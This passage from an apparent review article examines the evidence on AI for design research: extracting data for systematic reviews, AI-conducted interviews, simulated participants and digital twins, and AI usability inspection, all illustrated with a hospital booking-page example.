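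AI also has trouble when a paper doesn't report the information it is asked to extract. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, 92.4% of GPT-4o's answers were acceptable, but false answers were more common for unreported items. AI can also miss results that a paper does report. In the two-year programme, o3-mini's extraction was less complete for studies with non-significant findings. If reminders made no difference at three hospitals and those results are left out of the table, reminders will look more effective than they are.

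*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for testing a more recent Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. The researchers will compare data extraction by the model plus a human check with extraction by people alone, using 100 medical trials. They also plan to test whether the model can find and correct its own errors. They won't check items on which both methods agree, so they will miss any mistake that both make.

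### Why the figures differ so much

Part of the spread comes from differences in scoring. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues did not count an incomplete entry as correct, while Helms Andersen and colleagues accepted an answer with one data point missing. The two-year programme measured accuracy and completeness separately, and reported a median accuracy of 100% for what the AI extracted and a median completeness of 92%. A stricter scoring rule would have combined these into a single, lower figure.

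Accuracy scores also depend on the reference standard. The screening tests by the otto-SR team and by Huotala and colleagues both treat the original reviewers' decisions as correct, so an AI system is marked wrong for keeping a study that those reviewers wrongly rejected. For extraction, the otto-SR team had people decide which answers were correct without knowing where each one came from, which is fairer but takes much more work.

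Models perform differently even when screening the same papers. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* compared three models on five reviews. From titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 found 90% to 100% of the relevant papers, and Qwen 2.5 found 77% to 89%. Results from newer medical tests are also more encouraging than those from the software engineering test. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* reports accuracy approaching 90% for GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on studies of infected joint replacements. It cites earlier tests on other topics that reported about 70%.

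Researchers can keep rewording a prompt until the AI does well on the same papers they use to score it, and the score is then a poor guide to how the AI will do on new papers. They can prevent this by setting aside the test papers before they start tuning the prompt. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues looked for this safeguard in 229 studies covering 440 tasks and found it reported for only one task.

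Some researchers may have locked their test papers without saying so, but readers can't tell. The studies also reported their protocols and model details poorly. Their authors still claimed that AI was ready for practical use in 47.5% of the tasks, almost always with qualifications. Cao, who leads otto-SR, co-wrote the survey, so this criticism doesn't come only from sceptics.

The easiest remedy for a design team is to run a small test of its own. The team could extract data from ten papers by hand, run the AI on the same papers and see which columns of the table the AI gets wrong. If the team then rewrites the prompt, it needs to test the new version on different papers.

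### Study quality and conclusions

Reviewers also judge each study's risk of bias, the chance that its methods distorted its result. The otto-SR team compared the system's ratings with settled human ratings for 345 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the system scored 0.98 with a checklist for randomised trials, 0.95 with one for observational studies and 0.74 with one for studies of diagnostic tests. None of these checklists is meant for interview studies or usability tests, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the system would rate much of what a design team reads.

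Sanchez-Piedra and colleagues let AI suggest possible weaknesses but left the ratings to people. The reviewers rated all five infusion pump studies at serious risk of bias, mainly because each compared a hospital before and after a change, with no control group. The hospital team will face the same problem in studies of appointment reminders. If missed appointments fell after a clinic introduced text messages, the cause might instead be an extra clerk hired that month. AI helped to spot reporting gaps, but the reviewers found it limited where the appraisal required interpretation.

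The otto-SR team reran and updated 12 Cochrane reviews through to their conclusions, starting from 146,276 records. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and wrongly excluded a median of zero per review. With the new data, the pooled results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Two human reviewers examined every discrepancy, and dual human review also verified the screening and extraction output behind the pooled results.

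The project's page still carries the first version's claim that AI can do such reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance", along with the statement that the rerun took two days. The preprint's latest abstract no longer includes any of this, though Cao's conference abstract of the same title repeated the "superhuman" claim in May 2026. According to the UBC Wiki, a librarians' guide, the tool had not been released to the public as of 2026, so outsiders can't easily test it on their own reviews.

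Most design teams will ask a chatbot what the studies found rather than pool the results statistically, and chatbots tend to overstate the findings. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, on almost 5,000 summaries of scientific texts. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that up to 73% of a model's summaries contained inaccurate conclusions.

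A typical error in AI summaries is to turn a result about particular people into a general rule. For example, a finding that reminders reduced missed appointments at two city clinics might become a claim that reminders reduce missed appointments. A rural hospital with patchy phone coverage could then budget for an effect that nobody has measured in a similar place. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of such a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in ones written by people. Asking for accuracy did not solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

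The models in that study are now old, but a follow-up suggests that newer models have the same tendency. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models including ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred general statements for reporting results, while the people in the study clearly disliked them. The hospital team can catch many of these errors by comparing each sentence of the summary with the paper's results and checking who took part and where.

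## Interviews conducted by AI

The hospital team can learn from published studies whether text reminders worked elsewhere, but only its own patients can explain why they miss appointments. An AI interviewer can ask them by voice or text chat without a researcher present, so the team could hear from hundreds of patients instead of twelve.

### From guide to follow-up question

The researcher first writes an interview guide, which lists the topics, the main questions and often some sample probes. A probe is a follow-up question that asks the participant to expand on an answer. After each answer, the system has to choose between probing and moving on.

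Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026), in *AInterviewer*, describe an open-source system that decides what to ask next using yes-or-no checks by a language model. Before a main question, the model checks whether the person has already answered it, in which case the system can reword it. Before each follow-up, it checks whether the person has refused to answer, and after each one, whether the question has had enough follow-ups. If not, the model writes another based on the interview guide and the conversation so far. For example, if a patient says she rang three times for an appointment and gave up, the model might ask what she did about the appointment after that.

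*The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) studies software that suggests questions to a human interviewer. Under one of its prompts, the model has to wait until the person finishes a sentence, work out what is missing or unclear, and write a follow-up question of at most 15 words. If it finds nothing worth exploring, it recommends moving on.

Systems differ in how much of the interview the model is allowed to write. With AInterviewer, the researcher writes every main question and can have the system ask it word for word, so the model adds only follow-up questions. Other systems give the model broad topics and let it write its own questions. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) places the platform from *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) in this second group.

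Fixed questions make patients' answers easier to compare, and the team can vet each question beforehand. But if the questions are all about the booking calendar, the follow-up questions will mostly be about the calendar too. A model with more freedom could ask further questions when a patient mentions that her daughter reads her letters to her, though it could also drift off topic.

Models don't reliably follow their instructions. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) told a voice version of GPT-4o to ask one question at a time. But 28.7% of the turns in which it asked a question contained two or more, and people often answered only the first.

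A newer model can also do worse with the same instructions. Before a large study in Germany, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026, *AI Conversational Interviewing*) tried replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5. GPT-5 lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so the team went back to GPT-4o.

### Where transcription fails

Many AI voice interviewers transcribe each answer before the language model receives it. A transcription error can therefore affect the next question as well as the later analysis.

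The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. The best result in *InterView-C* (2026), a collection of German survey interviews, was 8.0%. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* reports an average of 9.4% across six conversations. Many such errors are harmless, but one patient in that study correctly spelled "radio" backwards to show he could concentrate, and the transcript contained only three of the five letters.

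Accents and specialist words cause more trouble. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) tested seven common tools on four videos of people with non-standard American accents and found average error rates of 17% to 31%. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) studied 13 men with non-standard British accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts, but most of the substituted words changed the meaning. In the *PAREDA* (2026) recordings of researchers discussing language technology, software got 45.8% of technical terms wrong, compared with 7.6% of grammatical words. The hospital could have similar problems with the names of clinics and drugs.

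Transcription software can also produce words that nobody said. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* reports that WhisperX, a widely used transcription program, occasionally repeated phrases or found speech in background chatter. It also tends to leave out hesitations. The people who corrected the *InterView-C* transcripts had to add about four in five of the "ums" by hand. A long "um" before "the website's fine" may be the most useful part of the answer, because it can signal doubt.

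The team can easily check all of this if it keeps the recordings. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, collected only AI-written summaries of 66 short interviews, so they couldn't tell how faithful the summaries were.

### AI compared with professional interviewers

*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of interviewing homeowners about replacing windows and doors. A system running on GPT-5.1 interviewed 139 people. Another 154 recorded spoken answers to fixed questions, with no follow-ups, and 24 talked to professional interviewers. The researchers worked with a company that sells AI interviews, a market research firm and a maker of building products.

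The researchers gave each method the same budget of about $5,000 instead of the same number of people, because a human-led interview cost $163 and an AI-led one $33. The money should have paid for 30 human-led interviews, but many people didn't turn up.

| Average per interview, unless stated | AI-led | Fixed questions | Human-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes the participant spoke | 8.1 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
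| Words the participant spoke | 952 | 609 | 1,404 |
| Themes: use of the product and feelings about it (of 3) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Themes: how they chose and bought (of 9) | 7.3 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Themes: brands they knew (of 4) | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Themes: opinion of one brand (of 6) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Customer needs found, whole group | 238 | 188 | 109 |

AI-led interviews covered more themes than human-led ones in three of the four parts. The researchers also scored depth, from 1 for a bare mention to 4 for a rich account. AI matched the professional interviewers in two parts and scored higher on opinions of the brand, but it scored lower on product use and feelings (2.51 against 2.96). The interview guide called for only three turns in that last part, but people said about four times as much to a human as to the AI.

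The theme counts favour an interviewer who works through a list, because the researchers took the themes from the objectives they had given the AI system as its goal. The professionals had the same objectives but could use their discretion, and spending five minutes on a surprising remark does not raise a professional's count. GPT-4o did the scoring.

AI found more customer needs than human interviewers because it conducted more interviews. When Deng and colleagues compared equal groups of 24 interviews, AI-led interviews found about 112 needs, human-led ones 109 and fixed questions 76. The totals are also inflated because the software counted similar wordings as separate needs. For example, four of the ten most common needs are about affordable or cost-effective windows. Even so, a team with $5,000 would probably learn more about the range of its customers' needs from 139 decent AI-led interviews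 than from 24 human-led ones.

People sounded more engaged with a human interviewer. Software that rates emotion in speech scored their voices as more positive, energetic and assertive than those of people who talked to AI. Its scores did not differ between the AI-led interviews and the fixed questions.

The abstract says the researchers randomly assigned people to all three methods, but according to the methods section they did so only for AI and fixed questions. They recruited the human-led group separately from the same online pool, and those participants had to book and keep an appointment, so they may have been more talkative to begin with. This weakens the comparison with human interviewers. There is good evidence that AI follow-ups improve on fixed questions, but less certain evidence that AI matches a professional interviewer.

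Deng and colleagues also used the AI-led and fixed-question interviews to build digital twins, which are language models that each answer as a particular person would, based on that person's data. The twins predicted how those people would rate advertisements that the interviews hadn't covered. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, twins built from AI-led interviews scored 0.743 and those built from fixed-question interviews scored 0.742. Twins built from demographic facts alone already scored about 0.73.

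The extra detail that helped researchers find needs therefore did not improve prediction. Adding the person's reaction to one similar advertisement raised the score to 0.787. The twins gave more analytical reasons than the real people, who often reacted to what they saw or heard. The hospital could probably predict patients' responses to a new page better by showing them a similar page than by interviewing them for longer.

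### Students in a text chat

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to an AI or human interviewer for a text-chat interview about asking for help with their studies. The AI interviewer, AInterviewer, ran on a small model with 7 billion parameters, and several of its developers took part in the study. The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts.

Students produced about 65% more text in AI-led interviews than in human-led ones, mainly because the AI system asked 31 questions on average and the human interviewers asked 14. The system took three seconds to write a question, while the human interviewers took 39 seconds to read an answer and type the next question. Students gave longer answers to the human interviewers on average (150 characters against 112), but that difference could be due to chance.

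Two coders rated the specificity of answers on a five-point scale. Human-led interviews averaged 3.8 and AI-led ones 3.6, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. The study had too few students to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points, which would matter in practice, so the result is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

The large number of questions also had a drawback. In seven of the 20 AI-led interviews, the system used every probe the guide allowed. Five students skipped a total of 22 questions, all in AI-led interviews. The researchers suggest that late probes may have felt repetitive, or that it's easier to ignore a machine.

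On the first day, the AI repeated questions and, in one interview, wrote long passages unrelated to the subject. The team discarded all four of that day's AI-led interviews, a sixth of those it ran, and revised the system. Leaving out the whole first day doesn't change the conclusions about quality. Anyone using such a system should read the first transcripts before inviting more people.

Much of AI's lead in this study comes from its faster typing. When Deng and colleagues ran spoken interviews, AI and human interviewers had a similar number of exchanges, and people said almost 50% more to the humans.

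The choice between speech and text also affects who takes part. Wuttke and colleagues analysed 571 AI-led interviews about migration. People used about twice as many words by voice as by text (609 against 300), but only 56% of voice users had no trouble giving answers, compared with 79% of text users. More people dropped out when they had to use voice. Text was more tiring, and answers got shorter after about ten turns.

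### Five AI interviewers and 450 people

In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared five published AI interviewers with each other. They ran all five on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so any differences came from how the systems were built. Each system interviewed 30 people on each of three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of AI in office work. Two of the six authors work at Listen Labs, which sells AI interviews.

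Repetition was the most common cause of a bad experience. One participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question". The system that covered the interview guide best asked a specific question about every subtopic, probed when an answer lacked detail and clearly announced a change of subject. A design team can specify and test these things.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether rehearsals with simulated participants could predict how an AI interviewer would do with real people. The rehearsals mostly did, with an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures, but the correlation for participants' comfort was only 0.60. Simulated participants said openly when a question made them uncomfortable, whereas real people often said nothing to the AI and reported the question or left a note in the survey afterwards. The system therefore had no signal to stop probing.

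### What the counts leave out

Silence is hard for AI to handle because a person who stops talking may have finished or may be working up to the important part. The interviewer in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) treats more than four seconds of silence as the end of an answer. In pre-tests by Wuttke and colleagues, some people felt that the AI cut in while they were still thinking, and the team had to adjust the AI's timing. Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite problem too, when long delays left people unsure whether the system was still running. None of these studies measured what is lost when an AI interviewer fills the kind of silence that Wealthsimple's Dalcin wants interviewers to hold.

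The platform in the study of homeowners could record video, but the model received only the transcribed words, so it also had no information about gestures. If a patient says the appointment letter is "fine" while turning it over to look for the phone number, a human interviewer can notice and ask about it.

The evidence on rapport is mixed. Five of the 15 participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues felt more comfortable or willing to share because nobody seemed to be judging them. Another said there was no need to go deeply into the answers. The system asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9% of its turns, while 27.1% were simple acknowledgements, which some participants found hollow. Answer length wouldn't have revealed these problems, because the typical answer was about 18 words, much the same as in a later conversation with a human researcher.

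Unplanned questions are the most serious omission for discovery, because a team that already knew what to ask would need fewer interviews. Ivey and colleagues did count useful answers that fell outside the interview guide, but they had no human interviewers for comparison. Professional interviewers also miss chances to ask unplanned questions. In one excerpt from the homeowner interviews, a participant wondered aloud how anyone can know which installer is best, and the interviewer next asked who else had been involved in the decision.

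Most of these interviews lasted about half an hour or less, and the participants came largely from online panels, universities and software work. Deng and colleagues cite a test by Geiecke and Jaravel in which sociologists rated AI voice interviews close to face-to-face ones by trained interviewers. But none of the comparisons covers interviews at a bedside or in someone's home, where the researcher also watches what people do. They also don't cover group interviews, repeat interviews that build trust over months, or conversations with people in distress or through an interpreter. Patients who gave up on the hospital's website may also be the least likely to open a link to an AI interviewer.

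## Simulated participants in place of real ones

Even when AI conducts the interviews, somebody has to recruit and pay the patients. A team that simulates its participants with a language model can skip this and have hundreds of responses the same day.

### How teams make simulated participants

The simplest method is a persona prompt. The hospital team describes a person, such as a 58-year-old woman who has diabetes and lives alone, adds a question or a picture of the booking page, and tells the model to answer as she would. For a larger group, the team writes more personas. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, build their personas from a catalogue of 1,290 attributes and rule out contradictions, such as a person who lives alone in a household of several people.

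A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the team can also send the same prompt many times and collect a spread of answers. Or the team can ask the model to estimate the spread directly, for example by asking how many of 100 patients like this one would click each button.

An agent can also use the design. It receives a screenshot, picks something to click, and repeats this with each new screenshot until it has finished the task.

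A digital twin simulates a specific real person. Its prompt contains what that person has already said, such as a two-hour interview or answers to several hundred survey questions, and the model predicts how they would answer a new question. Researchers can check the prediction directly by asking the person the same question.

How accurate the simulation must be depends on its use. A team that pilots a study on simulated participants uses them to find confusing questions and decide what to test, and real people will still take part later. A team that predicts an average, such as the share of patients who would prefer a text message to a letter, needs that figure to be right but can tolerate errors about individuals. A team that replaces its participants relies on the simulation for everything, including the differences between patients and the problems nobody thought to ask about.

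Zhu's team describes twelve cases for industry partners, most of them close to piloting. In one, simulated visitors tried the sign-up pages of a professional network. About 98% reached the sign-up entrance, but only about 1% said they would register. In explaining their answers, they mentioned identity checks and what would happen to their documents. This hint would be useful to a team about to spend a month on the site's navigation. Zhu and colleagues present such results as hypotheses to test with people, not as validated predictions.

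In another of their cases, simulated clients judged two revisions of a business contract. The revision that improved both the payment and the liability terms won 17.25 percentage points more acceptance than the one that improved only liability. When the researchers left out the persona descriptions, it won 15.5 points less than the other revision. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the personas may not explain the whole reversal, but a team that wrote personas with little detail could easily have picked the other contract.

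### Evidence that simulation can predict answers

The most encouraging results for twins come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

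In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, twins built from the interview plus other survey answers matched 72.8% of their person's answers exactly. People repeated 79.5% of their own answers. Personas with only demographic facts reached 60.4%, barely better than giving everybody the most common answer (59.3%). The extra information therefore helped a lot with attitudes, but it didn't help with the games, where no prompted simulation predicted people's choices better than guessing the average.

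In the five experiments, effects that were large among people were mostly large among the twins too (correlation 0.92). But the effects were typically about five times as large among the twins. If the hospital used such a simulation to decide how many patients to recruit for a real test, it would recruit too few.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. The researchers collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. Park and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* as evidence that language models can sometimes predict the results of experiments they haven't seen, and that the models overestimate the effects.

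Simulation can also roughly estimate how demanding a task is. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) had 162 people draft emails, shop on mock websites or solve a mystery with a chatbot, and then rate the workload on six standard scales. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same tasks. Their ratings matched the human ones best, with a correlation of up to 0.83, when the agents took on a human persona and carried out the task. Part of that correlation probably comes from easy predictions, such as that drafting an email takes more mental than physical effort.

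Each task had a plain version and two harder ones, and the agents correctly rated both harder versions as more work than the plain one. They were less good at telling which of the two was harder. One of the harder shopping sites had more complicated rules, while the other hid item names until the shopper hovered over a picture and replaced sizes such as "Small" with numbers. People rated the site with hidden names as more work than the one with complicated rules, but the agents ranked them the other way round. The agents also reversed people's ranking of the two harder email versions, though the difference in people's ratings there was only marginal. The hospital wants to find faults like bad labelling, so it couldn't rely on Kuo and colleagues' method to choose between two flawed pages.

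Models predict fairly well how a group will split over survey questions, provided the researcher asks for the split. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured the gap between real and simulated answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum). For US attitudes, four models scored between 0.01 and 0.02 when they estimated the probability of each answer, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 when they gave one answer per persona. A team that only wants an average may therefore get better results by asking for probabilities than by collecting single answers from simulated individuals.

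### Twelve first-click tests, repeated with GPT

Surveys collect opinions, but designers mostly need to know what people will do. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) examined behaviour with first-click tests, in which people see a picture of a page, get a task and show where they would click first. These are among the simplest usability tests, so a simulation that fails at them will probably struggle with a task that takes ten clicks.

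The researchers took twelve studies that organisations had run for their own purposes, on subjects including healthcare and public administration. The studies had a total of 3,431 participants, 45 tasks and 120 follow-up questions. In pretests, the models couldn't reliably say where things were on the page, so the researchers gave them a list of the clickable areas along with the picture. For the main comparison, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole group of participants, including age, education and personality, and estimated how many would click each area.

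The distribution of simulated clicks differed significantly from that of real clicks in 53% of the tasks. The most popular area was the same in 71% of the tasks, so a team using GPT-4.1 only to find the most common first click would have been wrong in 29% of them. Real participants clicked nine different areas per task on average, while simulated participants clicked 5.4.

GPT-4.1 usually gave nearly all the clicks to one area whose label was related to the wording of the task. Real people's clicks were more spread out, and their mistakes made sense. They confused labels that looked alike, clicked banners, or went to the contact page when they couldn't find what they needed. The simulation mostly left these clicks out and added others that few or no real people had made.

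Suppose the hospital's task is "Change your appointment" and the page has a button marked "Change appointment". Almost all the simulated patients will probably click it. If a third of real patients look for the phone number instead, because they have always phoned, the team won't find out and will conclude that the page works. As Kuric and colleagues point out, the model then predicts the designer's intentions better than it predicts users' behaviour.

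They tried several ways to improve the results:

- GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on spread its clicks over more areas, but wasn't significantly closer to people on the other click measures. It did worse than GPT-4.1 on the multiple-choice follow-up questions.
- Detailed descriptions of the participants produced no better clicks than generic ones.
- Changing how random the output was made no significant difference to the clicks.
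- Simulating participants one at a time, each with their own profile, was much worse. The clicks differed significantly from the real ones in 96% of tasks, because nearly every persona chose the same area.

The written answers had similar problems. They were more positive than the real ones, and their praise or criticism of the page tended to be general. Some simulated participants complained about loading speed, although the page was a still picture. When one task mentioned a family, some called the page "family-friendly", which no real participant did.

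All three authors work at UXtweak, a company that sells testing with real users, and the twelve studies came from its customers. The company could lose business if simulation worked, though the paper declares no competing interests. The prompts are public but the customers' data are not, so outsiders can't rerun the full comparison. The 53% also depends partly on sample size, since a test with many participants can detect even small differences. Sample size is a less likely explanation for the wrong favourites and the missing clicks.

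Kuric's team expects future models to have the same problems because it attributes them to how language models work. The lack of progress from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 gives this prediction some support, but two models from one company, both now superseded, are not enough to confirm it. The team also doubts that simulated participants are safe to use in pilot studies, since a model that misjudges how people read a page may also misjudge how they read a question.

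### A simulation against a lookup table

Chen's team tested how a simulated participant that gets 59% of a person's answers right compares with a much simpler method. The researchers used half of the real respondents to build a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people of the same age, sex, education and so on. They then used the table to predict the other half's answers, and compared it with personas run on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models.

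On ten questions about US attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best model matched it, and the weakest scored 49.6%. On 16 questions about values in 63 countries, the table scored 38.8% and no model scored above 27.7%.

The table has an advantage because it contains real answers to the test questions. A hospital with a new booking page has no such table, so the tie on US attitudes is a better result for the models than it looks. However, the models may have been trained on the published survey results. A team that has survey data from people like its users should start with that data.

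Simulated answers can also misrepresent differences between groups, which is more worrying for designers. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks in the real data, but up to 67% in the simulated data. In Sonnet 4.6's simulated answers, the wrong group appeared as the most extreme in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In the hospital's case, a simulation might show older patients insisting on the phone and younger ones on an app when the two groups barely differ, and the hospital would then build two services.

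Larger models didn't reduce this stereotyping. Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to personas made from demographic facts, and Park's results suggest that richer information helps. Using interviews and survey answers together roughly halved most of the distortions that Park's team measured.

### Nineteen studies of digital twins

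Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had less success with rich information. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking and preferences. In 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and news sharing, they asked the people and their twins the same questions. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1.

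Park's accuracy figures count only exact matches, while Peng's give partial credit for near misses. For example, answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83 on Peng's measure. The figures are therefore comparable only within a column.

| Source of the prediction | Park and colleagues: exact matches on survey questions | Peng and colleagues: closeness to the real answer |
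|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.629 |
| One guess or prompt for everybody | 59.3% | 0.734 |
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| Full twin | 72.8% | 0.748 |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

In Peng's studies, giving digital twins hundreds of a person's earlier answers, on top of demographic facts, brought their responses almost no closer to that person's. The extra answers did help to rank people, for instance by how keen they were on a product, but the correlation between twins and people was still only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone. The twins' group averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which the researchers calculated is about as accurate as asking ten real people. Asking more people would reduce the error, but adding more twins wouldn't, because twins tend to be wrong in the same direction.

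The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures. Their answers showed more knowledge than those of their human counterparts, more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about targeted advertising. The twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. A hospital that tests a booking page on such twins could overestimate how well patients will receive it, and would learn least about the patients most likely to struggle with it.

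The most likely reason for the gap between the two studies is how closely the new questions matched the information the twins already had. According to Park's analysis, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Peng's questions were mostly about unfamiliar situations. Deng's twins of window buyers also fit this explanation, because they gained nothing from AI follow-up questions but did gain from a reaction to a similar advertisement. The difference in models is a less likely reason. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any model Peng's team tried, but switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro brought that team no overall improvement.

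Buyers should also check how a quoted accuracy was calculated. Peng's team notes that the 85% in the first version of Park's study is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. On Park's current figures, predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75% on that measure.

Each twin also has to be built from data about a real person. Park's participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. That may be good value for a company that will question the same customers' twins for a year, but the hospital would still have to recruit its patients.

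### Why a simulated experiment can mislead

Suppose the hospital wants to compare two booking pages, a plain one and one that looks like a phone app. In a real experiment, it would show each patient one page at random. This spreads patients who are confident with technology evenly between the pages, so any clear difference in the results comes from the pages.

Comparing the two pages with simulated patients can fail even when the personas are identical. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Illusion of Intervention*. The persona leaves most of the patient unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from everything in the prompt, including the page. In the text the model learned from, people who use app-like pages tend to be confident with technology. So, given the same persona, it responds to the app-like page as a confident patient might and to the plain page as a less confident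 one.

In a hypothetical example, half of the real patients who fit the persona are confident and half are not. The model predicts exactly how each type would react, but the page changes the proportion of confident patients the model simulates.

| | Confident patients who would use it | Less confident patients who would use it | Real result (50% confident) | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
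| Plain page | 80% | 60% | 70% | 68% (40% confident) |
| App-like page | 80% | 40% | 60% | 76% (90% confident) |

Real patients prefer the plain page to the app-like one by 10 points, but simulated patients prefer the app-like page by 8. Simulating 10,000 patients would not correct this error and would make the team more confident in the wrong result.

In symbols, let *L* be the facts in the persona, *x* the traits it leaves open, *a* the page and *Y* the response. The average response to a page is then:

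- in a real experiment, the sum over *x* of P(*x* | *L*) × E[*Y* | *a*, *x*]
- in a simulation, the sum over *x* of P(*x* | *a*, *L*) × E[*Y* | *a*, *x*]

The only difference is the extra *a* in the first term. A real patient's traits exist before she sees the page, so the page can't change them. In the simulation, the model fills in the traits after the page is assigned, so they can depend on the page, and random assignment can't balance them. Statisticians call this confounding, and it is the usual weakness of studies that only observe what people chose.

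To detect the problem, Lin's team asks the simulated users about something the design couldn't have changed, such as their race or political party. The hospital could ask whether they used online banking last year. If 40% say yes after seeing the plain page and 90% after seeing the app-like one, the two groups aren't the same kind of people. The researchers measure the gap by adding the differences in the share giving each answer and halving the total, which gives 0.5 here. Identical groups would score 0, apart from chance variation.

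The team can fix this by adding the missing trait to the persona. It collects answers about confidence after both pages, pools them, assigns each persona one at random, and runs both pages again with those answers fixed. In the example, 65% of personas would be confident whichever page they saw. The plain page would score 73% and the app-like one 66%, so the right page wins, but by 7 points instead of 10 because the share of confident personas still differs from the real one. The team then repeats the check and adds more traits if the groups still differ.

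Lin and colleagues found such shifts in several models, including Gemini 3 Flash, both in opinion surveys and in conversations about books and films. Adding traits often reduced the shifts, but the choice of traits mattered. General facts such as region, income and education sometimes made the groups less alike at first, while questions closely related to the experiment worked better. For GPT-OSS-20B, adding traits made little difference in the conversations.

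A more capable model may not solve this either, because the shift comes from skill at inferring context. In the film conversations, the two smallest and oldest models shifted least. A low score on the check doesn't prove that the comparison is fair, because the question about online banking can't detect a change in something else, such as how ill the simulated patients are. Even a fair comparison can give the wrong answer if simulated patients don't react to either page as real ones would, as happened with GPT's clicks.

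## Finding usability problems with AI

Besides asking a model to act as a patient, the hospital team can ask it to find faults in the new booking page. Experts look for such faults through heuristic evaluation and usability testing.

In a heuristic evaluation, the usual form of inspection, each evaluator first checks the screens alone. Most use Jakob Nielsen's ten design principles, or heuristics, such as keeping users informed about what is happening and letting them undo a mistake. The evaluators rate each problem from 0 (not a problem) to 4 (a catastrophe that must be fixed before release), then merge their lists.

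Usability tests take more time and money than inspections. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) puts the cost of a five-participant study at $10,000 to $50,000.

For an inspection, the team gives a model the heuristics along with screenshots, a screen recording or the page's source code, and the model lists the problems it finds. The system in *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) checks one heuristic at a time, then merges repeated reports and ranks them by severity. After a usability test, AI can search the recordings or transcripts for moments when a participant got stuck.

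### How many problems people find

Human evaluators also miss many usability problems. In one of the original studies of heuristic evaluation, which Zhong and colleagues cite, single evaluators found 20% to 50% of the problems, and groups of five found 55% to 90%. In a follow-up, three to five usability specialists found 74% to 87%, while five non-experts found 50%.

Experts also disagree when they watch the same users. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators analysed the same four videotaped tests. Together they found 93 problems, but only 20% of these were found by all four, and 46% were found by just one. They agreed more on severe problems, of which 41% were found by all four and 22% by just one.

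This disagreement is known as the evaluator effect. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found it among both novice and experienced evaluators, when they detected problems and when they rated their severity. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports that agreement between evaluators ranges from 5% to 65%.

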